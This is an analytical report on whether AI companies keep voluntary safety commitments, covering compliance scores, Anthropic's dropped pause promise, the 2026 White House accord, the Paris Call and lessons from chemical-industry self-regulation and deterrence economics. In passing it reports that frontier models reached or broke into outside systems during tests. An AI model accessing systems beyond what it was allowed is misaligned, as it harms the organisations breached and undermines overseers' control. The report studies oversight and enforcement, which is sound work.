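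The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple met only four, though it had signed just five months before the cut-off. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and none met all three of its indicators.

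A company could score zero without having broken its promise, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they could not find enough evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as a company with none. Secrecy is partly justified for model weights, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. But for each security indicator, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

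Companies averaged 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, and half of them scored zero. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for low scores here, because a reward can't attract reports unless people know about it. If there is no public evidence that a company had such a programme for its AI, it probably didn't have one.

Other choices made the scores too generous. Watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly passed by default. The researchers also gave companies credit for a constructive step even if they did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

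A company could also dispute whether a commitment applied to it. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, which may not have met either description. They also acknowledge that some commitments made little sense for some signatories, such as the commitment to secure model weights, which was also scored for companies that mostly don't develop models.

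The study's biggest limitation is that it cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scorers may have promised largely what they were already doing. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did to meet a commitment six months after making it. To be useful, these reports would also have to include what the company was doing before.

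### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The deadline probably explains the rush of new frameworks in early 2025, which brought the total to twelve by March. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary promise can work. It probably worked because each company had to produce one public document by a known date, and anyone could list the companies that hadn't.

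Even so, six of the twenty signatories still had no framework in late 2025, and they seem to have faced few consequences beyond appearing on METR's list.

A company could also keep this promise with a very weak document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

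The researchers did this work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, and based their criteria on an earlier proposal by one of them. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This comparison between AI companies is harder to dismiss than the one with nuclear power, to which a developer could reasonably object because that industry had decades to develop its practices.

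The gap was largest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. A company that adopted all the best practices would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The immaturity of AI safety research is a poor explanation for this gap, because appointing an auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough and other industries have long done it.

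Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. But vague wording makes a breach hard to establish. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. None scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that promises to consider a pause when a risk is "severe" can continue after a short discussion without breaking its promise.

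The researchers concluded that the frameworks were more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. Without a log of changes, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

Direct evidence of whether companies follow their frameworks is scarce. Much of it comes from companies' own disclosures, such as the shortfalls Anthropic reported in 2024, or from watchdog complaints, such as the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers. Neither is a good basis for comparing companies, because some companies may be more candid than others and watchdogs can report only what they happen to notice.

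### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic once described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise to the public not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. GovAI notes that Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026.

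The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise therefore already depended on what competitors did, but the exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding.

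Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead and it could lose some of its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought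 honesty about constraints was better than commitments "that won't be followed in practice". They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

This argument is convincing if the promise had no effect, but a promise can influence a company that might eventually break it. While the promise was in force, as Williams and Freund acknowledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. Williams and Freund don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic publishes a report that finds the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

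The old policy probably changed some of what Anthropic did. The company had promised stronger protections once its models became capable enough to help with biological and chemical weapons, and it introduced them in 2025, which Holden Karnofsky said took a great deal of work. Version 3.0 kept those protections and mainly weakened promises about safeguards Anthropic had not yet built, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models.

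Anthropic also relaxed its duties for models that could automate AI research. The old policy required an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 replaced this threshold and a higher one with a single threshold, at which Anthropic committed to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which are not binding. Nine months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new threshold. The old policy would probably have required the affirmative case by then. Anthropic's Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, but the company can continue even if a report finds the risk too high.

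Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its promise to pause, because it changed the policy before publicly reaching a point where it would have had to stop. A study comparing the company's conduct with the policy in force on each date would find no violation. People who had relied on the promise would reasonably see it differently, and some told Anthropic that it had made the commitment look more binding than it was. GovAI agrees that the company failed to correct that impression.

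The criticism grew sharply before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Within a week, the Center counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

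The number of signatures is weak evidence about the pause itself, because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they can hardly all have had the same objection. Still, the accusation of racing bears directly on Anthropic's defence, because the company says it had to drop the promise to stay near the front. People who think the world is safer with Anthropic there will probably accept this, while those who think Anthropic makes the race faster will see it as an admission. Anthropic's honesty about the change doesn't settle which of them is right.

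GovAI's analysts argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. They add that it could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. Neither promise would have required it to fall far behind its competitors.

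### A "morally binding" accord

Governments and companies continued to write voluntary agreements in 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an August meeting between the White House and the leading developers produced a framework that the government did not publish. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies have kept their promises under it.

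The next agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, was public. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as two pages long, including a page of signatures. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

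The accord has four layers. Each company must have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

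This is a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. An auditor who finds a faulty control can report it to directors, who can replace the executives responsible. But the only consequence in the four layers is that the company must fix the problem. None of them requires the company to tell the public or the government what the auditor found, so a company could receive a damning audit every year and still appear fully compliant.

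Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a signatory falsely told customers that it had met the commitments, a regulator could still try to treat the claim as deceptive, as California has done with OpenAI's other statements about safety.

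A lot depends on how much power the internal team has. The accord requires companies to "empower" it, and the 2023 commitments used the same word about trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept the earlier promise, and only Google and Inflection passed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that on the day of the White House signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns from their own staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but lacked the authority to stop the tests. A company could create the new team without giving it that authority.

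The White House later added deadlines. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing Semafor, reported that companies should have their internal teams and outside evaluators in place by December 31, 2026, and their controls and board committees by January 31, 2027. The people who check the controls are due a month before the controls, perhaps because the controls take longer to build. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a date, but after Seoul there is some reason to think the dates will help anyway, provided outsiders can tell who has met them.

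Opinions differed on how much the accord achieved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start, and its text leaves room for later laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as closer to complete, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. These views will be easier to test in February 2027, when all the accord's deadlines will have passed.

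### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the full text of which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. The declaration does not name any such standards, so a company in a country that has none has nothing to comply with.

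The wording is weaker where a commitment would burden developers more. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having a way to shut down models under their control, even during training. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could satisfy the second phrase by continuing to do what it already does. Developers merely acknowledge the risk that safeguards could be removed from models anyone can download.

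The table compares the two agreements using the parts of an enforceable rule.

| Part | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Disclosure of known risks, shutdown mechanisms, compliance with national standards |
| Deadline | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027, added later | None |
| Detection | Internal team and outside evaluator | Outside evaluators where appropriate; whistleblowers |
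| Decision-maker | A committee of the company's own board | National authorities, for the standards they set or recognise |
| Consequence | The company repairs the problem | None specified |
| Publication | Not required by the four layers | Non-sensitive findings of evaluations |

The Paris Call could do more than the accord to expose breaches. Governments commit to offering employees and others secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. On consequences, governments only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage.

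It isn't entirely clear who signed which text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, published a day later, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. It also includes "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, which the Canadian version does not. These differences are small, but anyone who later accused a signatory of resisting verification would first have to establish which version it had signed.

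Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on either list for Paris. Mistral AI appears on both. The declaration says the Seoul commitments helped lay the groundwork for cooperation, but in late 2025 METR's index still showed Mistral without the framework it had promised in Seoul. Mistral may have written one since, but the Paris Call did not require signatories to have kept their Seoul commitments.

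## Does a promise need a sanction to be credible?

A signature on the Paris Call does not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Some promises are credible without a formal penalty, because they cost little to keep or because the company would lose customers or staff by breaking them. But when promises are expensive to keep and hard to check, evidence from other industries suggests that companies often sign them to improve their reputation and then change little, unless someone outside the industry can find breaches and make them costly.

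### When a signature carries information

Suppose two AI developers promise to test every model for dangerous abilities. One would run the tests anyway, while the other plans to skip them whenever it is in a hurry. If there is no penalty for skipping a test, both will sign, because signing improves their reputations. Customers and governments then learn nothing from the signatures, and the careful company gets no credit for the money it spends on testing.

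Economists divide this problem into adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the companies with the most to hide, and moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once membership protects them from criticism.

Let *b* be the value of the reputation a company gains by signing a promise, *c* the cost of keeping it, and *s* the loss the company can expect from breaking it. Signing and keeping the promise is worth *b* − *c*, signing and breaking it is worth *b* − *s*, and not signing is worth zero. Signing and then breaking the promise is therefore the best choice only if *s* is smaller than both *b* and *c*. If *s* is larger than *c*, any company that signs will keep its word. If *s* is larger than *b*, a company that doesn't intend to keep the promise is better off not signing.

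The loss *s* from breaking a promise includes lost customers and embarrassment as well as fines, so a promise can be credible without a legal penalty. When *c*, the burden of keeping the promise, is close to zero, even a small *s* is enough. This is consistent with AI companies' good record on easy promises, such as describing what their models can do.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment they expect. In the simplest form of his model, a rule deters a breach when *p* × *F* > *G*, where *F* is the size of the penalty, *G* is the gain from the breach, and *p* is the probability that the offender is penalised. Somebody has to discover the breach, prove it and decide to punish it, so *p* can be small even if breaches are common knowledge inside the company.

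A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $960 million a week, is considering whether to skip a safety test that would delay a new model by a week. Its older models would keep selling during the delay, so it would lose only the extra profit from the new model. If the new model would raise revenue by 10% and half of that increase would be profit, skipping the test is worth about $48 million.

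The table compares the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53, $1 million, with the 3% of turnover that the EU can fine large providers of general-purpose models. For this developer, 3% is $1.5 billion.

| Chance of paying the fine | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Expected cost of a 3% fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $500,000 | $750 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $150 million |
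| 3.2% | $32,000 | $48 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | $15 million |

The $1 million fine is too small, because a developer certain to pay it would still be $47 million better off skipping the test. The 3% fine is large enough if the chance of paying it is above roughly 3.2%. For a six-week delay, as long as the one Anthropic accepted in November 2026, the gain from skipping the test would be about $288 million, and the chance of paying the 3% fine would have to exceed 19%.

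Both fines are maximums. If a regulator asked for only a tenth of the EU maximum, the chance of paying would have to be above 32% to deter even the one-week breach. Skipping a test also risks an accident, a lawsuit and a scandal, which add to the expected cost. Few managers would do this calculation explicitly, but they would notice if the worst legal outcome cost less than an hour's revenue, as a $1 million fine would here.

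Better detection can raise the expected penalty as much as a bigger fine can, which is one reason dated records matter. For example, raising the chance that a violator pays from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected penalty by ten.

### Responsible Care and its members

The best-studied promise without a sanction is Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most of the public didn't distinguish between companies, so competitors' accidents also hurt careful manufacturers.

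The association required all its members to join the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Frontier safety frameworks are similar, since developers also choose many of their own thresholds and mostly judge their own compliance.

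King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated what a plant of a given size and sector would normally emit, and compared each plant's emissions with that figure.

Companies with high emissions for their sector were more likely to be members, as were companies in high-emission sectors. After the programme began, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but this was a weak test because few companies joined or left during the period. They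 found no sign that membership improved companies' performance, and they advise caution about any claim that it made performance worse.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew outside attention to non-members, which would mean that joining partly protected companies from scrutiny.

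Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies chose whether to join, and some may have joined precisely because they found pollution hard to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect the plant being studied. In an example from their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, but it would not by itself change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. This assumes that Dow doesn't apply what it learns in New Jersey at its other plants.

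In the published study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of progress. The working paper used a smaller sample and found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and some versions of its analysis showed increases of 7% to 9%. The evidence that membership didn't reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it raised pollution.

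The results for accidents were different. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. Their presentation *Does industry self‐regulation reduce industrial accidents?* describes reportable accidents as those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The true effect is uncertain, but both methods found that membership reduced accidents.

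The contrast probably arises because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and stops production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. A voluntary code can teach companies how to do what is already in their interest. By analogy, promises without sanctions should work fairly well for AI failures that hurt the developer's own business, such as an agent that deletes customers' files. They should work less well for catastrophic risks, since most of the victims would be outsiders and the damage could far exceed what the developer could pay.

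Companies still seem to have gained a better reputation from Responsible Care. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. Members may have earned part of this protection through their better safety record, but it did not depend on cutting pollution.

In 2005 the programme made third-party certification mandatory, which should have helped if the main problem was that nobody checked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant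 effect on accidents.

These results are a warning for agreements such as the White House accord, which adds outside auditors but no penalty, though they don't prove that certification had no effect. Certifiers may have checked whether companies had the right procedures rather than whether emissions fell, or companies may have had little to lose from a poor result. An auditor helps enforcement only if the audit covers what the public cares about and somebody acts on the findings.

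### Who can impose the sanction

Expelling companies that break the rules seems to affect who joins. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, at least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies and another tended to attract cleaner ones. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. Lenox calls the explanation based on expulsion speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out others. But it fits the algebra, because expulsion takes away the reputation that would have attracted a careless company.

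Expulsion is close to the strongest penalty an industry can impose on its own. Lenox describes New England lobster fishers who cut the buoys from overfishers' traps, and medieval traders who had cheats removed from the Champagne fairs. Modern companies can't destroy a rival's property, competition law restricts collective boycotts and fines, and a member that dislikes a penalty can leave. AI developers would face the same limits if they tried to punish one another, so a serious sanction would probably have to come from the state, or from customers and insurers acting separately.

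The favourable example of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute evaluates its members' plants, and King and Lenox report that it twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He later called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because the institute could rely on the regulator's power to close a plant.

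Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and a disaster at one could hurt them all. But Rees thought it also helped that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators. AI developers compete intensely, and no American regulator routinely decides whether a frontier model may operate. The nuclear evidence is also a case study rather than a controlled comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the institute.

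King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the result and know enough to judge it. Andrew King similarly writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation.

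Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. But they were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because those that volunteered freely meant it. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep theirs. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's good intentions but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

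This suggests that a government could inspect all frontier AI developers regularly without threatening them with penalties over every promise, and reserve penalties for those that ignore what the inspectors find.

### Penalties that start small

Elinor Ostrom's findings in *Governing the Commons* (1990) seem to contradict Becker. She studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations, and found that their penalties for a first offence were often very small. A farmer who took water out of turn might be fined less than the water was worth. Penalties grew for repeat or serious offences.

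Small fines worked partly because neighbours were likely to notice a breach and remember it. A fine also reassured everyone else that the rule was in force. People are more willing to restrain themselves when they know that others can't take advantage of them. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* makes the same point about chemical companies, most of which may comply voluntarily only if somebody coerces the few that would not. An AI developer that delays a release to run a test has a similar interest in knowing that its competitors can't skip it.

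AI developers can't watch one another the way farmers can, so a low first penalty would need good detection and a much heavier penalty for further violations.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose a strategy of escalating enforcement, which they draw as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the base, because companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

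A regulator of frontier AI could respond to a late risk report with a warning and a new deadline, then a fine if the developer missed that deadline too. If a developer released a model without a required test, the regulator could suspend the model until the test was complete. American law has the fewest provisions for the more severe sanctions. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes both fines and requiring a licence before deployment. A licence would give the regulator something to suspend, but it would also make the timing of every release depend on how quickly officials worked.

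The pyramid works poorly for catastrophic risks because the first breach might be the disaster. Starting with persuasion makes sense for paperwork and for honest mistakes with small consequences. But a developer that knowingly turns off the safeguards on a model able to help with biological weapons should expect the regulator to start near the top of the pyramid.

### A penalty on paper

Local Law 144, a New York City rule on AI, has carried penalties since July 2023, but they seem to have changed little at first. The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must hire an independent auditor each year to check the software for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

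For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent notices by email. The law also applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example when the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each described its hiring process. Outsiders could not distinguish exempt employers from those breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

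Staying silent could also cost an employer less. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed bias could expose the employer to a discrimination case costing far more. Nearly all the published audits showed results above the 80% ratio that American employers use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The software may have been mostly fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them.

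Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law depended on complaints, and few job seekers could know they had something to complain about. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

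If all 17 were real breaches, the agency caught about one in 17, or 6%. Those employers had all published something, and the agency was presumably even less likely to catch one that had published nothing. At a 6% chance of being caught, even the theoretical maximum fine has an expected cost of about $33,000 a year. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and interviews with employers, so it may catch a larger share of breaches.

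The two failures need different fixes. Better inspectors would find more defective audits, but they could not easily tell which employers were exempt unless employers had to record why they believed the law didn't apply to their software. Frontier developers should have to keep the same kind of record when they decide that a model falls below a danger threshold.

### Whether companies will promise less

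A serious objection to sanctions is that companies can avoid them by promising less, and SB 53 already gives them a reason to do so. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash studied voluntary environmental programmes run by American government agencies. These programmes offered larger rewards than other programmes but also demanded more from members. The rewards were generally too small to make up for the extra demands, so participation was low.

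More cautious promises would be a loss for AI, because frontier safety frameworks grew partly out of ambitious voluntary promises. Lawyers would have deleted many of those promises if they had needed to defend each sentence in court.

Some of the promises that companies would withdraw to avoid penalties are worth little anyway. If a company withdraws a commitment as soon as breaking it carries a penalty, outsiders learn that they should not have relied on it. The remaining promises become more informative. A legal minimum, like the one California's government has proposed, would protect the most important duties. Above that minimum, companies could separate binding commitments from goals, and be penalized for missing a goal only if they lied about it. This would let companies set ambitious goals, though they would probably label as many commitments as possible as goals.

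### When a fine becomes a price

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) is the standard evidence that a penalty can backfire. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late to collect their children. Late arrivals at those centres rose to almost twice their previous level and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine.

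Before day-care centers fined parents for late pickups, parents probably felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. The fine let them treat the extra time as a service they had bought, and removing the fine did not bring the guilt back. A small fine for skipping a safety test could do similar damage inside an AI company. An engineer who objects that the test is a duty to the public would have to answer a manager who has already included $1 million for the fine in the launch budget.

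This is a good argument against small fixed fines, but it doesn't show that larger or rising penalties fail. Parents paid the same amount for the tenth late arrival as for the first, and the 10-shekel fine was small compared with a monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. Many companies also already compare the cost of obeying a rule with the cost of breaking it, so a fine may have less guilt to remove than it did with parents.

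Regulators can also require a developer that skips a test to pay the fine and take its model offline until it completes the test, so that it cannot treat the fine as permission. In the earlier illustration, the developer would lose the $48 million it hoped to gain by skipping the test, and probably more, because customers dislike interruptions.

### Whether punishment hides mistakes

Fear of punishment can stop a company and its staff from reporting failures, or even looking for them. *Null Compliance* cites economic research showing that companies report themselves only when this costs less than keeping quiet. The most useful information about AI safety often comes from developers' own disclosures, and a regulator that fined developers for every disclosure would soon receive fewer.

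The usual solution is a lower penalty for companies that come forward. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reduces or waives part of its penalties when a company finds, reports and corrects its own violation. Becker's condition limits the discount. In the illustration, a developer that hides its breach and has a 10% chance of paying a $1.5 billion fine can expect to lose $150 million, so it has reason to report itself if it would pay less than that. The reduced penalty must still exceed $48 million, or the developer could skip the test, confess and keep a profit.

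If the chance of discovery is only 1%, hiding the breach has an expected cost of $15 million. A reduced penalty would have to be below that to encourage a confession, which is too low to remove the gain from the breach. Leniency for deliberate breaches therefore works only if the regulator has a fair chance of discovering them without help. Honest mistakes are easier to handle. Nobody planned to profit from them, so the regulator can waive the penalty completely if the company reports the problem promptly and fixes it.

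### Reputation, hiring and customers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that market pressure already pushes developers towards better behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that a particular responsible practice was why they chose Anthropic. After a few did, he writes, other companies became much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate these forces because they work quietly.

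This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety, so losing them could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. Amodei has an interest in the argument, since it supports Anthropic's decision to build frontier models, and he offers his own experience rather than data. But similar pressure mattered in the chemical industry, where King and Lenox found that companies with well-known names and brands were more likely to join Responsible Care.

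Those companies joined a programme that didn't reduce its members' pollution, which illustrates the main problem with relying on reputation. A job candidate can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but usually can't see whether anyone ran the tests or whether the filters were on. Lenox adds that activists with poor information often attack the largest company rather than the worst one, and may even target a company that discloses its problems.

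Reputation works better when outsiders have good data, such as the emissions reports that King and Lenox used. AI has no equivalent record of which developers completed which tests, and developers with more to hide are less likely to create one voluntarily.

Amodei doesn't treat reputation as a complete substitute for law. He accepts that commercial competition can lower standards, and he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of development.

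Legal penalties can also strengthen market pressure. Johnston (2005) argues that everyday transactions add to the incentives that enforcement creates, because investors and buyers consider possible sanctions whenever they trade or restructure a company. In the illustration, a prospective shareholder would have good reason to ask for the developer's test records before investing if the possible fine were $1.5 billion, but not if it were $1 million.

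## How do financial regulators enforce rules and record-keeping?

Financial regulators often act on a broken rule before anyone can show harm. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fines brokers for missing records regardless of what the records contained, and bank regulators can stop a bank from growing until it repairs its controls. Under other laws, executives can lose their own money or go to prison. For fifteen years, regulators have also supervised how banks check their mathematical models, which is the closest thing in finance to AI governance. The results are mixed, and in 2026 American bank regulators made it harder for their examiners to act on weak procedures and poor documentation.

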